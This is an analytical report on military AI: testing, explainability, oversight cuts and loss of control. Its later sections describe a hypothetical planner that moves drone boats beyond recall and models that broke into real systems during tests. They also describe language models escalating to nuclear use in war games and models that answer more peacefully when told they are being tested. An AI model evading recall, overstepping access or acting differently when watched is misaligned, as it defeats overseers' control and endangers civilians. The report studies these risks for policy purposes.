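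The test shows how easily an army can complete a training programme without teaching the intended skill. It does not prove that the remedies cannot work, because poorly trained crews would do badly with any equipment. Hawley wanted crews to practise on confusing situations instead of drills. This training takes months but does not increase the time needed to fire. The control centre does increase it, because more people have to share information within seconds. It was modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The crew of the USS Vincennes was working in such a centre when it mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter.

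A forced delay might have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify it. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew could have died waiting. Delaying a strike on a building is much less risky. A compulsory ten-minute pause need not reduce the number of strikes in a day, because staff can work on other targets in the meantime. A mobile launcher, however, may escape in those ten minutes. A pause is also of little use if nobody learns anything during it.

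Independent confirmation better addresses the problem in Gaza and Minab, but only if it is truly independent. Suppose one reviewer misses one error in ten. A second who uses different evidence, and also misses one in ten, would cut the errors that get through to one in a hundred. If both reviewers use the same database, they may miss the same errors. For example, loading the missing identification codes would have given the battery a second way to recognise the Tornado, but a power failure on board may have disabled both.

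Checking targets properly takes staff. If reviewing the evidence afresh takes half an hour per target, confirming 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. That would occupy 21 teams for the whole first day of the Iran war, or three teams working eight-hour days for the four weeks before it. Checking the 37,000 names in Gaza would take 100 officers about 23 days. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that there is no time in war to build a case against every junior militant. At this rate the army would have had time, but it would have bombed fewer people in the first weeks.

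Some of the simplest remedies take effect before anyone has to decide. After the Tornado inquiry, the Ministry of Defence began introducing an identification check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for all failures of the identification equipment. The inquiry also criticised the missile criteria, and tighter criteria would have kept the false alarm off the crew's screen. A similar fix for Minab would be software that blocks a target with old intelligence until someone has looked at a recent image. This would slow down only the entries that need checking, though staff who had already ignored the warnings would presumably want a way to override the block.

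## Predictability and explainability

People who launch or supervise a weapon have to know what to expect from it. If a loitering munition meant to hunt one model of armoured vehicle dives on a combine harvester, its users will want to know whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake, why the software made it, and what the munition did in its last minutes. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in the conditions where they use it. Explainability is how far they can get a true and usable account of why it produced an output. Traceability is whether records let them reconstruct how engineers built the system and what it did.

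A system can be predictable without being explainable. For example, tests might show that a munition mistakes roughly one in fifty harvesters for its target, nearly always in low evening light, even though no engineer can say why. A commander could still predict the munition's behaviour well enough to use it, by not launching it in the evening.

An older munition might follow a written rule to attack anything with tracks, a hot engine and a length of more than seven metres. If it attacked a harvester, anyone could read the rule afterwards and see that the harvester fitted it, even though nobody thought of harvesters when writing the rule. Another munition might radio back every image with a score for each object. Investigators could see that the harvester's score rose from 0.41 to 0.93 but still not learn what in the image raised it. If jamming had cut the link, the images and scores would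 have been destroyed with the munition.

### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A weapon can therefore fail even when nothing in it is broken. For example, the Patriot computer that classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad for that airspace.

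An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A munition that goes off course and crashes into a lake has failed, but the crash is not an unintended engagement.

The definition depends on what people meant to hit, so some cases are hard to classify. The staff who approved the strike at Minab apparently meant to hit that building because they thought it belonged to a naval base. A weapon that flies to the coordinates it was given has worked correctly, so testing it would not have exposed the mistake.

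The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. This definition is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable, just as they decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

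### Why a weapon can surprise people who tested it

Software that learns from examples can pick up the wrong pattern, like the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but brakes for a certain shade of red.

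This makes changed conditions dangerous. An autonomous vehicle built for American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain, or on a track with no markings. Troops also find new uses for their equipment. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other static targets, but aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. They could see how the bomb behaved and adjust. When a force finds a new use for an autonomous weapon, testers have to do much of this observing and adjusting beforehand, because there may be no operator to do so during the attack.

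An enemy is a harder problem than the weather because an enemy looks for weaknesses. Suppose a detector mistakes a lorry for a tank only when a tarpaulin lies across it at one particular angle. In random trials this might happen once in 10,000 passes. Once the enemy discovers it, they will put a tarpaulin at that angle on every decoy lorry, and the failure rate from the trials will be a poor guide to how often the detector fails in combat. An enemy can exploit similar errors to hide real tanks. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls such tricks "evasion" and requires testers to try them.

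Swarms can behave in ways that no single drone does. Ten drones that share information form 45 pairs that can affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose one drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and reports it. If the others treat every repeat of that report as a new sighting, the swarm may soon have a dozen "confirmations" of one error, even though each drone passed its own tests. The manual calls unexpected patterns from such interactions "emergent behaviour", which the directive requires developers to analyse.

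Systems that keep learning after deployment are not yet widespread, but they are even harder to predict, because test results apply only to the version tested. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may not help it in a desert. The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training.

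The manual has some good answers to these problems. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike anything in the training data. They must also examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was designed for. A weapon could therefore score well for accuracy and still do badly because its operators cannot tell when it is about to go wrong.

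But the manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon said it would add them when test procedures had matured. Maven included language models by the time of the Iran war, so the armed forces were using generative AI in targeting before the manual covered how to test it.

Engineers can also limit what an unpredictable system can do. In runtime assurance, a simpler, fully predictable program monitors the complicated one and can take over and put the system into a safe state. This works well for limits that engineers can define exactly, such as the edge of a search area, but badly for a rule such as "do not attack a lorry carrying refugees", because the simpler program would have to recognise such a lorry reliably, which is the problem the complicated program has not solved.

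### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the Army wants to show that its munition picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 flights. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the flights are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, the Army needs enough flights that a munition with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. So 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

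*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The Army therefore needs about 3,000 flights without a failure, which would take 2,000 hours at forty minutes each. If one flight fails, the Army needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 flights without a failure.

Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Three thousand flights over open desert without a failure are almost no evidence of how the weapon would perform over a town. If the Army divides the flights equally among ten kinds of terrain, it has 300 for each, which is only enough to show that the failure rate on each is below about 1 in 100. The Department of Defense guidebook warns against repeating the same test conditions, and estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors could combine into billions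 or trillions of situations.

Developers cannot fly a trillion tests, so they rely heavily on simulation. A computer can run 3,000 simulated flights cheaply, but if its programmers forgot to include harvesters, those flights will not show how the munition responds to them. Strictly speaking, the count of tests also starts again with each software update, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect how the munition picks targets. This is easier to show for written rules than for a retrained model.

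Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that launches 5,000 of these munitions should expect about five wrong attacks.

### A good detector that is usually wrong

Accuracy figures also mislead when targets are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriot crews in 2003. The effect can be much stronger when software searches for people. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 people in a town, of whom 10 are fighters. If it finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 9 fighters and about 50 people who are not fighters.

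| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other people | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 58.5 people on average, of whom only 9 are fighters, so about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 95 per cent of people correctly. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99 per cent correctly, because only 1 per cent of the people are fighters.

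If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 25 others, and about 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. A commander who has learned to trust its alarms at the front line could therefore be badly wrong to trust them in a town behind the lines. For nine in ten of its alarms in the town to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000, a fiftieth of its current rate.

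Anyone approving an attack therefore needs to know how common the targets are in that area, which may be what they are using the software to find out.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Independent testers are supposed to catch claims that rest on too few tests or on tests run under the wrong conditions. Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after problems with weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the tests. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the plans for operational tests and assesses the results. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to set standards for the data that forces collect once an autonomous weapon is in use.

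In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by GAO, which investigates for Congress, reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173.

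Other counts of the office's original size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, including 82 civilians. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, put it at 126 civilian posts and the budget cut at almost 80 per cent (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In every count, the order left 30 civilians.

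The remaining staff told GAO that, even with a shorter list, they each had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract.

Former officials gave a milder view in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), saying the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. This view has some merit, because the services still have to test their weapons and Section 3 of the directive applies whether or not a weapon is on the oversight list. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to test it in conditions where it does well, and someone outside the service is better placed to object. Staff also worried that the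 services could use the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some testing. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026.

The public has lost information too. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The annual reports were among the few places where outsiders could read that an American weapon had done badly in a test.

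### How software explains itself, and how that can mislead

Better testing would not let the analyst with 58 alarms identify the nine correct ones. An explanation of each alarm might, if the explanations for false alarms look different from those for correct ones. Developers use several methods to produce explanations, but all of them can make a wrong answer look right.

A saliency map is a coloured layer over an image that marks the parts with the most influence on the software's output. It can be made by calculating how much the software's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the score falls. If the map for a supposed tank highlights the trees behind it, the analyst has good reason to doubt the identification. But the map shows only where the influential pixels are, so people have to guess what about them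 mattered. A bright patch on a lorry's roof might mean that the software reacted to the roof's shape, a painted cross or a shadow. An analyst who already thinks the lorry is a launcher will probably see the patch as confirmation.

Example-based explanations show the analyst the pictures from the training data that most resemble the new one. People justify identifications to each other in a similar way, and the examples can reveal that the training data contained nothing like the new object. However, the software usually measures resemblance with the same internal features it used to classify the object. If those features cannot separate a harvester from an armoured vehicle, software that mistakes a harvester for an armoured vehicle will support the mistake with photographs of real armoured vehicles. Showing the closest pictures from other categories as well would help, since one of them might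 be a harvester.

A language model can generate an explanation in ordinary sentences, but it produces them as it does any other text, one likely word after another, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the recommendation. Suppose an officer's request mentions that headquarters suspects a certain building. The model recommends the building and cites the vehicles parked outside, but it would have recommended the building without them because of the hint. The officer then appears to have independent support for headquarters' suspicion, when the recommendation came from that suspicion. Of the three methods, this one seems the most likely to mislead a busy person, because the explanation reads like a note from a competent colleague.

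Testers can partly check any of these explanations by changing whatever it cites and running the software again. If the model still recommends the building after someone deletes the parked vehicles from the data, the vehicles were probably not the reason. The check takes time and some technical skill, so it suits testers and investigators better than an officer who has ninety seconds to decide.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

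DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, conceived its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, research teams worked on models that are easier to explain, ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. The programme aimed to help users trust AI systems to an appropriate degree, which sometimes means trusting them less.

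*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment that paired people with AI helpers in a small game built inside the strategy video game StarCraft II. The researchers measured how people did by themselves, then with a helper, and then with a helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. With the explanations, people became better at predicting when the helper would do well or badly, and the pairs performed better. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

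They also found that people start out with "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, and that much of the work was correcting them. This is useful for training courses, since operators could study how a weapon behaves long before using it. The study is less informative about explanations under pressure, because its participants had a strong incentive to understand the AI, whereas the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described superiors shouting for more targets.

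Other studies are less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews experiments with users who are not AI experts. In one comparison, neither of the explanation methods tested significantly improved people's performance on the task. In another, explanations of individual outputs did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence score. In a study of 60 people, meaningless explanations made it harder for them to judge how well the system was performing. The review also cites a 2024 survey of such studies, which found often inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

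Part of the inconsistency arises because researchers measure different things. Some test whether people make better decisions, some test whether people know when to trust the system, and others ask people how well they think they understand it. An explanation can easily make people feel they understand a system better without improving their decisions or their sense of when to trust it. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites research in which more detailed explanations increased people's trust but may also have led them to rely on the system too much. That would make matters worse for someone already prone to automation bias.

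The same paper cites a study in which the order of the system's right and wrong answers affected people's understanding and performance more than the explanations did. If this holds for soldiers, they may come to trust a weapon too much because it happens to do well in its first week, and later explanations may not correct this. Trainers could use the effect by making sure recruits see the system fail early.

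One small study in the 2025 review suggests that changing the system itself could help people understand it. The 25 participants understood an AI better when it used fewer features, its errors were less random and the boundary between its categories was simpler. A detector that always fails in fog may therefore be easier to work with than one that fails half as often for no visible reason.

None of these experiments involved a real decision to attack, and most used members of the public or simple tasks, so they do not show that explanations are useless in targeting. They do show that a defence ministry should test whether adding explanations improves its officers' decisions, rather than assume that it will.

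### What the official principles demand

Armed forces have made carefully worded commitments to understand their AI. The U.S. Department of Defense's "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The principle mostly concerns how engineers built the system, so good documentation of the training data could satisfy it even if nobody could reconstruct what a given munition did on a particular occasion.

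Directive 3000.09 also requires the technology in a weapon to be "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology, but the software does not have to give reasons for each target. An engineer who can describe how the detector works might meet this requirement without being able to say why it chose a harvester as a target.

NATO combined explainability and traceability in one principle in 2021. Under this principle, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of reviews and validation by the alliance or its members. As with NATO's other principles, each member decides what this means for its own weapons.

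Britain's JSP 936 applies the ethical principles of the ministry's 2022 policy, including "understanding". That principle covers both a system and its outputs, and makes the means of understanding them part of the design. Of the three, it comes closest to requiring an account of an individual recommendation. But it too calls only for an "appropriate" understanding, and doesn't specify whether an officer must have one before approving an attack.

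None of the three clearly requires a reason for each target or a record of each attack, though the Senate committee's draft rules would require the record. The Department of Defense guidebook describes how such a record might be kept. Engineers build in tools, called "cognitive instrumentation", that log sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision. Testers can use the log to tell whether a mistake came from a bad sensor, a coding error or too little training data.

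The guidebook acknowledges that this adds cost, can give analysts more data than they can handle, and may still not make an AI component understandable. The log is also hard to recover from a munition that destroys itself. The munition could transmit a short summary just before impact, but the transmission may reveal its position, and jamming may block it.

### Reliability or reasons

Some engineers and officers value a weapon's reliability over its explainability. Aircrews rely on missile seekers whose signal processing they could not describe, because years of tests and firings have shown what the seekers do. Reliability can be measured, while the studies suggest that explanations often add little and sometimes create false confidence. People living near a target would presumably prefer a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time for obscure reasons to one that is right 90 per cent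 of the time for clear ones.

The opposing view starts from the commander's legal duties. Each attack has to be lawful in itself, and an average does not show whether a particular lorry is one of the exceptions. If the software gives a reason for flagging a target, the commander can challenge it. For example, if it flagged a man because he changes phones often, an officer who knows that he repairs phones for a living can object. If it gives only a score of 0.94, the officer cannot tell whether that knowledge is relevant. Reasons also matter afterwards, since a court would want to know what information the commander had and whether relying on it was reasonable.

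The legal argument is right that a score is not enough, but that does not mean commanders need an account of how the software works. They mostly need evidence about the target, such as the image, its date, who collected it and what else it might show. The building at Minab was a school with children inside. A perfect explanation of the targeting software might have shown, accurately, that the building was listed as part of a naval facility, but a recent photograph would have been more useful.

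Officers using a decision-support system should be able to see the underlying evidence and have time to examine it. Explanations of the model are useful if tests show that they improve decisions. Reliability still matters because it determines how many bad recommendations officers have to catch.

Predictability matters more than explainability for a weapon that picks its own targets, because nobody will read an explanation between the moment it finds a target and the moment it attacks. Explanations can help engineers find a fault beforehand and investigators understand it later, but the commander has to rely on a prediction when deciding whether to launch. Without tests in conditions like those where the weapon will be used, the commander has no good basis for launching it.

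## Loss of control over more capable systems

Most of the weapons in service follow written rules or compare what they detect with a stored profile. Software that can plan, write code and operate other programs raises further problems, and armed forces have started to use it in their headquarters. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. It can happen in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

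### Four ways to lose control

Suppose a navy sends a dozen armed drone boats to patrol its side of a disputed strait, with an AI planner to direct them.

- Malfunction: a software fault makes one boat ignore an order to return.
- Enemy takeover: an opponent breaks into the control link and steers the boats, or feeds them false positions.
- Fast escalation: the boats on both sides work as designed, but each fleet reacts to the other's movements, and within a minute they are firing.
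- Unintended pursuit of the task: the planner has orders to keep the strait under constant watch. Recalls interrupt the watch, so it sends the boats where recall orders cannot reach them.

The U.S. Department of Defense deals with malfunction and enemy takeover at length in Directive 3000.09. The directive's list of causes of failure also includes cyber-attacks and supply chain infiltration. NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, likewise names "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks".

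Neither document mentions escalation between opposing systems. The directive requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but these tests are meant to show that the American weapon still works. A weapon could pass them and still trigger the other side's weapons.

Both documents only loosely address systems that pursue their tasks in unwanted ways. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and people to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This wording covers the planner in the example, but it does not distinguish a confused system from a competent one with a bad plan. A confused system can usually be detected because it does its job badly, while the planner would appear to be doing very well until somebody tried to recall a boat.

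Britain, NATO and China say less in public about losing control of more capable systems. NATO's principle on deactivating systems applies whatever the cause of the unintended behaviour. Britain's JSP 936 does not appear to treat highly capable systems as a separate problem. China's 2018 list nearly describes loss of control, but only in weapons that China calls unacceptable. None of the three appears to have published a procedure for handling escalation between opposing systems.

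### What NSPM-11 means by control

In NSPM-11 the White House requires that all AI adopted for national security be designed to have four properties:

- Reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
- Steerability: people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues the objectives they give it.
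- Controllability: people can monitor the system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

Reliability and robustness mainly concern malfunction. A reliable drone boat returns when recalled in normal weather, and a robust one still does so in a storm. Neither property helps if the system has the wrong objective. Robustness could make matters worse, because the system would keep pursuing that objective in conditions nobody had planned for.

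Steerability is the most ambitious requirement because engineers have to influence what the system aims at as well as block bad outputs. If a weapon follows written rules, engineers can edit them, but to steer a language model they rely on training and instructions, neither of which guarantees that the model will pursue the intended objective in a new situation.

The definition of controllability is weaker than the term suggests because it does not specify who must monitor the system or how quickly they must be able to act, and it does not mention an off switch. An officer who grounds a fleet of drones the morning after they attacked the wrong convoy has monitored the results and taken corrective action, as the definition requires. If a munition searches for targets without a radio link, operators cannot correct it during the search, so it either fails the definition or meets it only because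 engineers can correct later munitions.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes the standard to mean that people can cut a system off the moment it goes wrong. That would be a sensible rule, but the definition doesn't contain it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, and questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

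All four properties describe a single system. Two opposing fleets could each have them and still escalate into a fight if their exchange moved faster than the corrective action.

The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to plan new computing facilities and an AI test range, which depends on Congress providing the money. By 3 October 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The strategy's stated aim is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, which are computer security terms that suit enemy takeover better than a system that goes wrong by itself. Agencies must also prioritise research on the four properties. Officials may classify the test methods, so outsiders may never learn how steerability is measured.

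Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". The Pentagon may lack the staff to act on these priorities. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

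### A committee on AI that does not exist yet

Congress has asked about much more capable AI more directly than the president has. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed it as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

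The committee must write policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or reach AGI. It must forecast how such systems could develop, assess what adversaries might do with them and propose defences. It must also propose guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making" and assess whether people will be able to override the AI. The law adds the words "to the extent practical", so the committee could conclude that human decisions are sometimes impractical.

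The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, and the chief digital and AI officer. The law does not list the director of operational testing or the under secretary for policy, who receives requests to approve autonomous weapons. The defense secretary can add them, but without them the committee would consist mostly of people who buy, build or use new systems.

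The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and release the unclassified part. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have made any of its work public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has met its deadlines. Its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027. Britain, NATO and China do not appear to have announced a comparable body.

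Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, explains that the US federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore refer to a chatbot that drafts memos, and American officials' recent use of it is not a sign that they are preparing for superintelligent systems.

### Tests that reached the real world

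The clearest recent examples of capable systems pursuing a task in unintended ways come from AI companies' own tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Human error set off Anthropic's incidents, so they were partly ordinary accidents. But these models carried on when they met an unfamiliar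 system, where a simpler program would probably have stopped. Directive 3000.09 would not cover a military version of such a tool, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

### The flash-war argument

A "flash war" would be a war that automated systems start or widen before people can stop them. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales faster than people could follow. The argument goes like this:

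1. Opposing forces will field systems that can use force without waiting for a person.
2. These systems will react to each other.
3. Some reactions will be more forceful than whatever set them off, either by design or because a system mistakes an accident for an attack.
4. The exchange will move faster than commanders can understand it and step in.
5. So a minor incident could grow into serious fighting that neither side's leaders chose.

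Ships' guns can already fire without waiting for human approval, as the argument assumes. But they shoot down incoming missiles, which gives the other side's systems little to react to. Using force without approval matters more as armed forces automate attacks. The argument also assumes that the two sides' systems react to each other, which they can do only where they can detect each other.

Whether the fighting grows depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose each side answers with *r* times the force it has just met. After *n* responses, the force has changed by a factor of:

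*r*ⁿ

If *r* is the ratio of each response's force to the force it answers, ten responses multiply the force by about 58 when *r* is 1.5 and reduce it to about a tenth when *r* is 0.8. With a response every two seconds, either outcome takes 20 seconds. Speed determines whether anyone can intervene, but even a fast exchange dies out if each system responds with less force than it meets. A navy could therefore lower the risk by programming its boats to respond this way, though it might not want to if it expected to lose boats as a result.

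War differs from stock trading, and some of the differences make war look safer. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. Boats have to move, missiles take time to arrive, and ammunition runs out, which gives people time that traders did not have. A government would also have to automate several levels of decision before a clash between boats could lead to air strikes on a mainland.

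A loss of control is harder to stop and undo in war than in a financial market. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall in prices, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. No one has the authority to pause both sides of a battle, and deaths cannot be reversed.

The argument is therefore more convincing for a flash skirmish than for a whole war. Cyber operations may be an exception, because nothing physical has to travel. A skirmish could still lead to war in the ordinary way, if each government believed the other had ordered it.

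### War games played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same language model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, even when the scenario contained no initial conflict, and some runs escalated suddenly with no obvious pattern. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers called their study a proof of concept, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested.

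Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

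In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to pick from a short list of options in 151 written scenarios. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The researchers repeated every question five times.

| Study | Size | How often models chose nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | Up to 0.2% of actions for the four safety-trained models; about 7% for the raw one |
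| Payne | 3 models, 21 games, 329 turns | Each model crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% to 86% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers; use itself in under 2% |

Some of the percentages are shares of actions, while others are shares of games or of single answers. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each of 20 turns would lead to nuclear use in about a third of games. This difference in units does not explain the whole gap, and the set-up of the test also seems to matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the nuclear threshold in 86 per cent of its games against an opponent, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use from the list.

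Time pressure may matter too. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice and a simulated accident raised it to the maximum.

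The accidents in Payne's games are the finding most relevant to the flash-war argument. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. But Payne cast the models as leaders of rival superpowers, one of them inclined to take risks, so some of this aggression may have come from the models playing their roles well.

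Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models tested escalated more when the researchers framed the scenario around coercion. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies. But a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice that varies this much when nothing has changed is not much use to a commander. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so they could not show whether experts would be more consistent.

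Test results may also make models look more peaceful than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the overall average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. Few real tests would state their purpose, but if a model can recognise a military test by other signs, its results may be a poor guide to what it will recommend in a headquarters.

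### Whether the evidence applies to real weapons

Little of this evidence applies directly to weapons in service. Harpy and Phalanx, for example, cannot bluff an opponent or recognise a test. A flash war between simple systems is still possible, because it requires only that their rules react to each other, but the war games do not show how likely this is.

Sceptics can also point out that governments are not proposing to let a chatbot run a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Britain, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would make such control a legal requirement in the United States. People are already dying because of old data and hurried checks. On this view, a defence ministry with few testers should have them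 test the weapons it already has.

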